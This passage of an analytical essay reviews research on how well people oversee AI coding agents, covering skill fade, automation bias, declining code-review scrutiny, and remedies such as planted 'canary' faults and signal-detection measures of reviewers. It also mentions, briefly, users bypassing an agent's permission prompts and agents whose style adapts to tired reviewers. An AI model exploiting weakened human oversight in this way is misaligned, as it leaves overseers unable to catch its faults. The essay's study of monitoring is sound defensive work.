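This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after giving up AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.72, just outside the interval. The two studies also counted different things, and doctors may become worse at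 spotting tiny growths while still finding the larger ones that the Norwegian trial recorded.

Another difference, Pedersen and colleagues point out, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when they did the others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen's team suggests that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. The team also cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for a mark may search less widely when examining without AI, and that loss would be more like Carla's than Anna's.

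However, the third phase in Norway gave the doctors practice at working without AI. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 examinations each in that phase, so they could have started out rusty and recovered, and their average performance would hardly show it. A developer who delegates most tasks and occasionally reviews something important without help is closer to the Polish doctors than to the Norwegian ones.

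In a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates in examinations without AI also held steady over three years, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the experience doctors gain over such a long period could hide a loss of skill. Experience gained during their own trial could likewise hide a loss among its less experienced doctors.

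Colonoscopy is also only lightly automated. The doctor still steers the camera and looks at every part of the bowel, and so gets far more practice than a developer who hands over a whole task and reads the trace. Developers may therefore lose their skill even if doctors keep theirs.

### Skills that never form

Bainbridge worried about operators who would take over an automated plant without ever having run it by hand. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something similar in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

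The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other worked without it. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant.

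Access to AI was assigned at random, so the gap in scores is unlikely to come from differences between the people. The developers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from fixing them, which Anthropic, where the research was done, suggests as an explanation for the debugging result.

Scores varied widely with how people used the AI. The four who let it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have preferred to ask about concepts.

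The trial is evidence that people who delegate their first task with a technology learn less about how it goes wrong. It measured what participants knew a few minutes after a short task, so it cannot show whether those who delegated would have caught up within a month. It also provides no evidence about Anna, because none of the participants had a skill to lose.

An experiment with a planted fault shows more directly how this can affect a reviewer. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built a web application for enrolling in courses. The researchers then removed the code that made it wait for the server and undo failed enrolments. The application still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restrictions looked for the fault mainly in the buttons and other visible parts, and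 paid little attention to the code that fetched the data. They had built the application with AI and had never needed to learn how that code worked.

Learning with AI does not always have this effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained on colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so it could easily be wrong about the size of the benefit or even its direction. A plausible reason for the difference from coding is that an AI that marks a polyp shows trainees what one looks like and still leaves them to examine it, while an AI that writes the code can keep learners from seeing the problem at all.

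Developers now often take on tasks they never learned to do. In August 2026 Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before, and analysed 331 answers. In 24.2% of the answers, developers described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One now set up deployment pipelines, "which I did not have the skills to do before", and another had moved from back-end work to working on whole systems.

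The category also includes people who write clearer English with AI, coordinate more projects, or get through work that used to take two engineers, so the result does not mean that a quarter of these developers approve work they cannot judge. Only 8.9% of those invited responded, and people with something impressive to report may have been keener to answer. The survey also relied on people's own reports of what they could do and did not measure how well they did it.

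Some of these developers may also be learning as they go. In about a third of all answers, people said AI helped them understand or learn things faster, such as an unfamiliar codebase. Choudhuri and colleagues think developers who take the time to understand each solution could become better able to judge the next one, while others could become "hollow orchestrators", who keep their role but can no longer follow the work they approve. The survey does not show how many developers are on each path. One respondent who still has the skill did worry about becoming like Anna. They called their domain knowledge a "bulwark" against the AI's fabrications and feared they would miss more as it went stale.

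### Do developers review less carefully over time?

None of the larger studies of working developers has measured the same people's detection rate before and after months of delegation. They rely on surveys and records from code-hosting services.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often as without AI. If that is accurate, they still get some of the practice that reviewing depends on, although fixing a bug with an agent's help may exercise less of the skill.

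Records of code review look more worrying at first. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. Over about seven months, these reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, and the increase in approvals was more closely related to each reviewer's experience with agents than to the date.

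Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload is the most likely cause. They argue that if reviewers had learned to trust good code, they would have approved more of it but inspected it just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers comment when they find something to object to. Better code would therefore get more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who reads every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality and that the agents received updates during the period.

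Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But developers may have been giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the difficult ones, which would have made human-written changes harder to approve without any shift in how reviewers judged them.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, reached a different conclusion with the same collection of agent-written code changes. Awan followed 669 developers before and after agents came into use in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among developers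 who work with agents:

effect of agents = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

If comments per review fell from 2.0 to 1.5 in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0. Without the comparison group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of agents. Awan attributes the more permissive reviews to wider changes in software development, and found that developers with agents put more effort into some tasks, writing 77% longer descriptions of their code changes and doing somewhat more testing.

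This is the best evidence against the idea that working with agents makes developers careless. Its main weakness is that developers in the comparison group, whose projects didn't use agents, may still have used AI in other ways. If general AI use makes people review less carefully, the effect would appear in both groups, and subtracting one group's result from the other's would remove it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports the idea of a general trend. Its analysis of 224 organisations working on AI found that by June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. The analysis could only identify AI use that leaves a trace, so some of those other changes probably contained AI-written code too.

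### What review speed and reverted changes can show

If reviewers had become worse at judging code, more bad changes might get through, and developers might undo more of them later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 196,212 code changes made by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had told developers to double their output with AI. Output per developer did double within ten months, and the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

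Meanwhile, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company therefore seems to have managed with less human review, at least in the short run.

That is reassuring about the company's code, but it says little about its reviewers. Roughly speaking, the share of changes that developers later revert is the product of three things:

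reverted share = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that review misses × share of missed faults that someone notices and reverts

A company's revert rate can stay the same while its reviewers get worse at finding faults, if its agents improve over the same period. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a fault, reviewers miss 40% of the faults, and someone later reverts a quarter of the missed ones. The company then reverts 1% of its changes. Two years later, the agents have improved and only 5% of changes contain a fault, but reviewers now miss 80% of the faults. If someone still reverts a quarter of the missed ones, the revert rate is still 1%, even though the reviewers' detection rate has dropped from 60% to 20%.

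A steady revert rate does rule out some possibilities. If the agents in this example had not improved, the same drop in detection would have doubled the rate to 2%, and the company would probably have noticed. But the faults people catch least often may be the ones nobody reverts. The shop's refund error would never appear in the figures, because customers who get an undeserved discount have little reason to complain. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people would once have found. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say that reverts and follow-up fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

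Other measures of quality have similar problems. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the average share of commits (saved code changes) that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9% after open-source projects adopted AI, while their automated test results showed no clear change. The projects may have produced more bugs, or developers may have used AI to fix old ones.

Review speed is even harder to interpret. Reviewers became more permissive in both studies, but Awan found that reviews became faster, while Yu and colleagues found that the typical time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues measured from when a change was submitted, so most of those hours were probably spent waiting in a queue. Reading time can also fall for good reasons, such as a clearer description or a simpler change. Speed is informative mainly at the extreme, because someone who approves a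 change to 90 files within a minute cannot have read it.

None of these measures can distinguish between Anna, Ben and Carla. He and colleagues report that the number of changes per reviewer at their company doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like people with a fixed amount of attention and twice as much to read than like people who have forgotten how to review. But fading skills might leave much the same records, because a reviewer who no longer sees the problems also approves without comment.

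## Which interventions kept monitoring skill

Of the three developers who approved the faulty discount, Carla needs a reason to stop at step 3, Anna needs practice, and Ben needs to learn how the shop stores refunds. Researchers have mostly tested remedies that suit Carla. Their experiments lasted a few hours and measured whether people kept checking a machine that was nearly always right. None followed people through months of delegation, so they are weak evidence about how to prevent skill fade.

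### Seeing the machine fail

The best-supported remedy is to let people see the machine fail early on. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested this with 88 engineering students who oversaw a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, a program named the cause and proposed a repair, which it carried out if the student confirmed. Students could first check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading appeared only when clicked, so the researchers knew which ones each student had looked at.

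For half of the students, the program's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the program fail before, 9 (20%) accepted this final diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (5%) who had. With so few errors, the true reduction in acceptance could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

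The benefit lasted as long as the researchers measured it, about two hours for the students given 20 correct diagnoses. Over that time, the students who had seen an early failure slowly regained trust in the program but kept checking it. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among the others. Both errors in the early-failure group came after the longer run of correct diagnoses, but two errors are too few to show that the benefit was wearing off.

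In this simulation, students who confirmed a wrong diagnosis found out because the repair failed and the warning light stayed red. A developer who approves the refund error gets no such signal, so ordinary work may never provide the experience that helped these students. The nearest equivalent is to plant a fault and tell the reviewer about it soon afterwards. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got similar feedback, and they resolved more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. But no comparison group did the second round without that feedback.

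The protection seems limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 23 students on an earlier version of the simulation and told all of them that the program could fail. For about half of them, the program also missed 2 of the 10 faults during training, without raising an alarm. In the 100-minute test that followed, the program gave nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the program missed another fault a little later, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%), apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first miss.

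The final fault did trigger an alarm, but the program gave the wrong diagnosis. 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students had learned from missed alarms to look for faults themselves, but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the program reported no fault.

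Trace reviewers can make both mistakes. A developer might conclude from 214 passing tests that nothing is wrong, which relies on an alarm that may not go off, or might accept a false diagnosis by believing the agent's statement about `total`. If people respond to traces in the same way, a developer who has seen tests miss bugs will become warier of passing tests but not of an agent's confident explanations, so training would have to include both missed bugs and false explanations.

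These results also suggest that the easiest remedy, telling people to be careful, is not enough. Every student in the 2008 experiment had been told that the program could fail and that they should cross-check it, but most of those with no other preparation still overlooked the first fault it missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, goes further and concludes that neither instructions nor training can prevent automation bias, even in experts. This may be too pessimistic about training. In Manzey's later experiment, seeing one failure made people much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, though some still did.

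Making people check more would not have protected everyone. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, 5 had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. The researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked what the readings had been. Four of the five could not answer correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal gas flow when the screen had shown a much lower one. A rule that reviewers must open certain files would not help someone who opens them without taking in what they show. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who caught a wrong diagnosis had slowed down at readings that did not fit it.

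### Taking over the checking for a while

A second remedy is to switch off the machine's help for a short time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, again used the simulated flight in which a program monitors the engine gauges while people do other tasks. Each person did three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, the program monitored the gauges, and people were poor at noticing malfunctions that it missed. Everyone in one group then took over the gauges for ten minutes, while in another group only people who had fallen short of a set standard did so. In the control groups, the program monitored the gauges throughout.

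Both groups that had taken over the gauges detected significantly more of the program's failures once it was handling the gauges again. The schedule left only 40 minutes to measure this, so it is unclear how much longer the improvement would have lasted. The group in which everyone took over provides stronger evidence, because the other group's members were selected for low scores, and people selected that way tend to do better the next time anyway.

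In this experiment, taking over meant watching the gauges without the program's help. The closest equivalent for a company would be to withhold its machine reviewer's findings on some traces and have developers look for faults unaided. Asking developers to write the code themselves would be a different remedy. Kessel and Wickens found that skill carries over from controlling to watching, which gives some reason to think this would help too, particularly for someone like Ben.

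It is not clear why ten minutes made a difference. People may have relearned what malfunctions look like, realised how often they happen, or broken the habit of leaving the gauges to the program. The last explanation fits the same laboratory's earlier finding that people kept checking a program whose reliability went up and down. If people mainly have to break a habit, any regular change in who does the checking might work. But if they have to relearn what faults look like, a developer will gain little from an hour spent checking fault-free traces unaided.

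The machine reviewer could examine the same traces as usual but hold back its findings until the developer has finished their own review. Developers would get practice and learn what they had missed, and the company would not have to give up any protection.

More recently, researchers have tried handing tasks back when a person's attention starts to fade. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) had 14 professional Italian controllers supervise simulated traffic at Munich airport for two 45-minute periods. In one period, the automation handled almost everything. In the other, a system estimated each controller's vigilance from the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Every five minutes, it lowered the automation level if vigilance had mostly been low, or raised it again if vigilance had recovered. At the lower level, controllers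 had to issue more instructions to aircraft and resolve conflicts themselves.

The average vigilance score fell by 50% between the first and last five minutes under constant high automation, compared with 21% under the adaptive system. Controllers using the adaptive system spent 39% of the time in a state it classed as low vigilance, compared with 60% under constant automation. They were also quicker to look at new aircraft on the screen.

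None of this shows that the controllers would have caught more faults. Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance, because someone who leaves the work to the automation does nothing that can be scored. The vigilance score may also be misleading. The researchers calibrated it for each controller on a 15-minute monitoring session, treating the first five minutes, when the controller had two questions to answer, as high vigilance and the last five as low. Having something to do might therefore raise the score without making people better at spotting trouble. At the lower setting, the system also highlighted aircraft the controller had not looked at and asked questions about the traffic, so the manual work may not have been what helped.

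The researchers also did not test whether the timing mattered, for instance by lowering the automation at random moments. In a review, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, criticises several other experiments on adaptive automation because they compared it only with manual work, so any benefit could have come from having automation at all. The review also describes a better-designed experiment in which students tracked a moving target. One group received help whenever an EEG showed that their workload was rising. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, whatever their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked best, which suggests that timing can matter.

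That system gave people more automation when they were struggling, whereas the air traffic system gave them less. Both can make sense because one person may miss faults from having too much to do and another from having too little. A developer supervising five agents would probably benefit from more machine checking, while someone who has just approved forty clean traces may need to do more of the checking themselves. Detecting only a decline in someone's reviews is not enough to choose between these remedies.

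For skill fade, the obvious extension of these ideas is a regular return to manual work, but so far there are more plans than results. According to the NRC, NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, planned to have its operators periodically do by hand some tasks that its plant would normally automate. We can't tell from a 90-minute experiment whether Anna would need an hour of manual work a week or a day a month to remember the `refunds` table.

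### Keeping people in the diagnosis

A company could also leave part of the task to people. The experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier is a good test of this, because both of their programs gave maritime students the same advice about faults on a ship. Students took fewer wrong actions when they had to enter the symptoms than when the program worked everything out alone. But *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), the original paper, reports that the students who had entered the symptoms, despite their more structured approach, did not perform measurably better once the programs were gone.

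The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a tool helps while people use it, but only weak evidence that the benefit lasts. With 30 students, a modest lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. Working in a structured way might also help more in harder situations. In another experiment in the same paper, students tended to deal with simultaneous disturbances one at a time, which made it harder for them to handle faults that spread from one part of the system to another.

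A review tool could work similarly. Before showing a verdict on the discount, it could list the tables from step 1 and ask the reviewer to mark the ones that affect what a customer has paid. Anyone who did this properly would have to think about `refunds`, even if the tool's designers didn't know beforehand that refunds were the problem. Ben might have to open the table to answer, and would learn something about the shop's database by doing so.

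Researchers have studied the same idea more generally as intermediate automation, in which a machine does part of a task and a person does the rest. Endsley and David Kaber found in 1999 that people had particular trouble resuming manual control after using automation that carried out actions for them. Manzey and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 56 students on the life-support simulation. Some students worked manually, and the others used one of three programs that diagnosed the fault. The first program only gave the diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the necessary steps once the student agreed. By the end, students who had used either of the first two programs were better at stabilising the system by hand than they had been at the start, but those who had used the third were not.

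With each of the three programs, students improved at diagnosing faults without help about as much as students who had worked manually throughout. This may be because they kept verifying the programs' diagnoses. On average, they looked at more than 90% of the readings they needed before confirming a repair. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so it may serve as practice. If this is also true of code, reviewers who test an agent's claims will keep some skill that they would lose by skimming. The students skipped more checks on the most complex faults, where verifying a diagnosis meant intervening in the system and watching what happened. They did so most often with the program that did everything. Reviewers may also be tempted to skip checks that require running the code.

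However, intermediate automation did not protect the students from wrong advice. Up to half of them followed the program's first wrong diagnosis, regardless of which program they had. This is discouraging for trace review, where people have to judge a machine's conclusions but seldom have to take over from it.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder got a different result in 2001 with pilots who had to respond to ice on the wings or tail. One aid told pilots where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. When either aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that made recommendations.

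These two experiments may not conflict. In Manzey's, the error was in the diagnosis, which all three programs gave. In Sarter and Schroeder's, the second aid answered a question for pilots that the first had left open. So the amount of work the machine does may matter less than whether it supplies the conclusion that the person is supposed to judge. An experiment described by the NRC offers some support for this, since students in a simulated air traffic task benefited more from automation that gathered information or carried out actions than from automation that analysed the situation or made decisions. For a reviewer of the discount, a tool that shows how the shop stores payments might therefore do less harm when it is wrong than one that marks the calculation as correct.

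People may also check more carefully if they gain nothing by approving quickly. In Manzey's experiment, students whose program did everything confirmed its diagnoses faster than the other students. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used a program that waited a fixed time before making the repair, and students could veto it during the wait. These students spent longer checking the diagnosis than students with a less automated program, and coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong effects of practice make this result hard to interpret. A company could similarly hold every approved code change for a fixed period, so that a hasty approval saves no time.

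### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People are more likely to agree with a machine's answer once they have seen it. Researchers have therefore designed cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think for themselves when they make a decision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend two of them for people who oversee agents: having overseers record their own view before they see the machine's, and letting them decide whether and when to see it.

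In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind with people choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals, using advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs than when the advice came only with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The task was a series of short, separate choices, so it differs considerably from reading a trace.

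For the discount, a reviewer could write down how to calculate a customer's spending before reading how the agent did it. Carla knows about the `refunds` table, so she would probably write "orders minus refunds" and then see that the agent's code does something else. Ben would write "add up the orders", see that the agent's code does the same, and might approve it with more confidence. Committing to a judgement first can only bring out knowledge that reviewers already have.

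What people commit to also matters. In Yan's experiment on supervising an agent, people who set general rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than people who judged the actions one by one. A rule written before the run may not cover the case that matters, but reviewers who have worked out their own answer to a problem have something specific to compare with the agent's.

The unpopularity of forcing functions is a practical problem because developers often choose their own tools and settings. Many Claude Code users have bypassed or silenced its permission prompts. Developers may switch off a forcing function within weeks or, if they can't, type whatever gets them to the next screen.

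Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reasoning probes, which are short questions that appear at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They cite a 2025 experiment in which Singh, Guan and Rieh used such prompts to encourage critical thinking in people searching with generative AI. The right answer to the example question would expose the refund error at once. But each probe adds another prompt, and Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts, so probes would probably work best if they were rare.

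### Accountability, rotation and breaks

Accountability has some direct support. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias in a simulated flight when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A company could come closest to this by asking reviewers to explain some of their approvals to a colleague. What people are accountable for probably matters, since a developer whose manager counts finished changes is accountable mainly for speed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

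Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Two reviewers who both trust the agent's summary may make the same mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between different tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. One of the two works they cite for this is the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. That experiment supports switching to unassisted work on the same task, but it did not test whether people monitor better after working on a different one.

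Rotation could do harm if it moves reviewers away from the systems they know. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people missed far more planted faults in unfamiliar code than in their own. The same objection applies to role separation, another proposal, under which the reviewer should not benefit from having the work approved. A disinterested reviewer has less reason to approve the discount without proper scrutiny, but may also know less about the checkout. A company might get both advantages by choosing someone who has worked on that code before and has no stake in the current change.

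Mitchell and colleagues do not report a measured effect of enforced breaks on fault detection. In Manzey's longer sessions, students had a break of about three minutes after every half-hour, and their checking did not decline significantly over two hours. But everyone in those sessions had the breaks, so the experiment cannot show whether the breaks made a difference.

The evidence is better for giving people time to review without other work. In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who monitored only the engine gauges caught the program's failures very efficiently. The 2010 review also concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. An hour set aside for reading traces might therefore help Carla more than a training course, although it would not give Ben the knowledge he lacks.

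### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies, some for the developers who build agents and some for the organisations that use them. They recommend combining several, partly because breaks, rotation, planted faults and audits do not depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. This reasoning is sensible, but it does not show that any particular combination works. Some remedies could also conflict with each other. For example, rotation could make it harder to assign reviewers who know the system.

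The table combines Mitchell and colleagues' inventory with the experiments described above. For the remedies listed as proposals, they report no measured effect on how well people catch an agent's faults, though other fields may have relevant tests. The two remedies marked "new" are their own ideas.

| Evidence | Remedy | Measured or intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on monitoring | Seeing the machine give a wrong diagnosis | 5% accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20%; measured for up to two hours |
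| Tested on monitoring | Meeting missed alarms in training | 18% overlooked the next missed fault, compared with 80%; no effect on accepting wrong diagnoses |
| Tested on monitoring | Taking over the checking for ten minutes | More failures detected during the next 40 minutes |
| Tested on monitoring | Reviewing without competing tasks | People caught most of the failures that others missed |
| Tested on monitoring | Accountability for performance or accuracy | Less automation bias |
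| Tested on monitoring | Entering the symptoms before getting advice | Fewer wrong actions; no difference in performance once the tool was gone |
| Tested on monitoring | Intermediate automation | Better manual control afterwards; mixed results when the machine's advice was wrong |
| Tested on monitoring | Less automation when vigilance falls | Smaller decline in vigilance; fault detection not measured |
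| Tested on other tasks | Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's, or choosing when to see it | Less overreliance in choices about meals, but lower user ratings |
| Tested on other tasks | Reasoning probes | Intended to encourage critical thinking; tried in searches with generative AI |
| Proposed | Limits on what an agent may do alone, and explicit checks before consequential actions | Save attention for decisions that need a person |
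| Proposed | Reviewing related actions together | Makes it easier to judge how they fit |
| Proposed | Regular work without AI | Preserves knowledge of the task |
| Proposed | Training in evaluating AI output and in noticing one's own fatigue | Directs scrutiny to likely errors and lapses of attention |
| Proposed | Breaks, shifts and moving between different tasks | Reduce fatigue |
| Proposed | Expert reviewers with no stake in approval | Provide both the ability and the motive to object |
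| Proposed | Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise (new) | Reveals declining scrutiny |
| Proposed | Tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire (new) | Reveals agents that adapt to weak oversight |
| Proposed | "Guardian agents" that watch how people and agents interact | Alert or assist a reviewer whose oversight is slipping |

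## Measuring whether reviewers still catch faults

A company that tries one of these remedies needs to know whether its reviewers then find more faults. It already has figures on how sure reviewers feel, how long they take and how often they approve, but all three can stay steady while reviewers get worse at finding them.

Confidence is the least useful measure, since the developers in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as confident after missing a defect as after resolving one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching reviewers' behaviour instead, looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, reviews that take no longer as the agent's work grows more complex, and reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. These are reasonable warning signs but, like code review records, they would look much the same if the agents had improved. To tell the difference,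 the company would have to know how many faults the traces contained.

Planting known faults in agent traces makes it possible to check whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining for the reviewer.

### What an approval is worth

A reviewer who rejects every trace has a perfect detection rate. A fair measure therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of clean traces that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

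detection rate (*H*) = faulty traces rejected / all faulty traces

false-alarm rate (*F*) = clean traces rejected / all clean traces

The table applies these to an invented batch of 1,000 traces, 50 of which (5%) contain a serious fault. Two of the reviewers have a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the third approves everything.

| | Finds 40% of faults | Finds 80% of faults | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
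| Faulty traces rejected | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Faulty traces approved | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean traces rejected | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Clean traces approved | 855 | 855 | 950 |
| Approval rate | 88.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Correct verdicts | 87.5% | 89.5% | 95% |
| Chance that an approved trace is faulty | 3.4% | 1.2% | 5% |

If *p* is the share of traces with a fault, the last row is:

chance of a fault after approval = *p*(1 − *H*) / [*p*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

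For the first reviewer, the chance that an approved trace is faulty is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855), or 3.4%. A review that finds 40% of faults therefore lowers the risk by only about a third, from 5% to 3.4%.

The second reviewer finds twice as many faults as the first, but their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, so a manager comparing those rates would hardly notice the difference. Ranking reviewers by their number of correct verdicts is even worse, because it puts the person who approves everything at the top.

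Raw accuracy can mislead when most traces get the same label. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers checked an automatic detector's verdicts on whether agents had genuinely verified their work. The researcher answered no for 75 of 81 traces, so a detector that always answered no would have agreed with the researcher 93% of the time. The study therefore also reports the detector's Cohen's kappa, which was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

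### Worse judgement or more reluctance to object

A reviewer's detection rate can fall because they have become worse at telling faulty traces from clean ones, or because they now want stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well someone tells the two kinds of trace apart, and the response criterion (*c*) measures how much evidence they want before saying that something is wrong:

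*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003) explains the first formula to people who run airport security. Doctors use "sensitivity" for the detection rate itself, which can cause confusion.

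Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of planted faults with 22% false alarms, and a year later finds 40% with 10% false alarms. Sensitivity is 1.03 both times, but the criterion has risen from 0.26 to 0.77. The reviewer can still tell good work from bad as well as before but has become less willing to flag faults. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 22%, sensitivity would have halved to 0.52, which would suggest a real loss of judgement.

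You can't tell from these formulas why sensitivity has fallen. If someone approved half the traces unread and judged the rest as well as ever, their hit rate would fall from 60% to 30% and their false-alarm rate from 22% to 11%. Their sensitivity would drop to 0.70 without any loss of skill, so Carla's figures could look like Anna's.

Both formulas also assume one verdict per trace. But a reviewer may object to several steps, and one trace can then produce a detection, a miss and a false alarm. Researchers who study medical images have the same problem and developed methods that count false alarms instead of using a percentage. A company also has to check that the reviewer objected to the planted fault and not to something else. Queen and colleagues, who planted 36 errors in an agent's paper, asked their reviewers to record where each problem was and explain it.

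False alarms are harder to measure than detections because the company needs traces it knows are clean. If a reviewer rejects an ordinary trace, somebody has to check whether the objection was right.

### How many planted faults a company needs

Suppose a reviewer finds 20 of 50 planted faults. The best estimate of their detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 60% to 40%, the company needs about 97 planted faults in each period it compares, and nearly 390 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%.

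A developer who reviews 100 traces a week, with a fault planted in one of every 50, gets two planted faults a week. Reaching 97 planted faults takes almost a year, and the company needs a second year for the comparison. By then, both the agents and the developer's job will probably have changed.

Pooling the results of ten such developers cuts each period to about five weeks. This is probably the most practical choice for a company, though it shows only whether the team has declined, not which member has. The company could instead plant faults five times as often, but reviewers would then see far more faults than in ordinary work, which might change how they review.

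### People miss more when faults are rare

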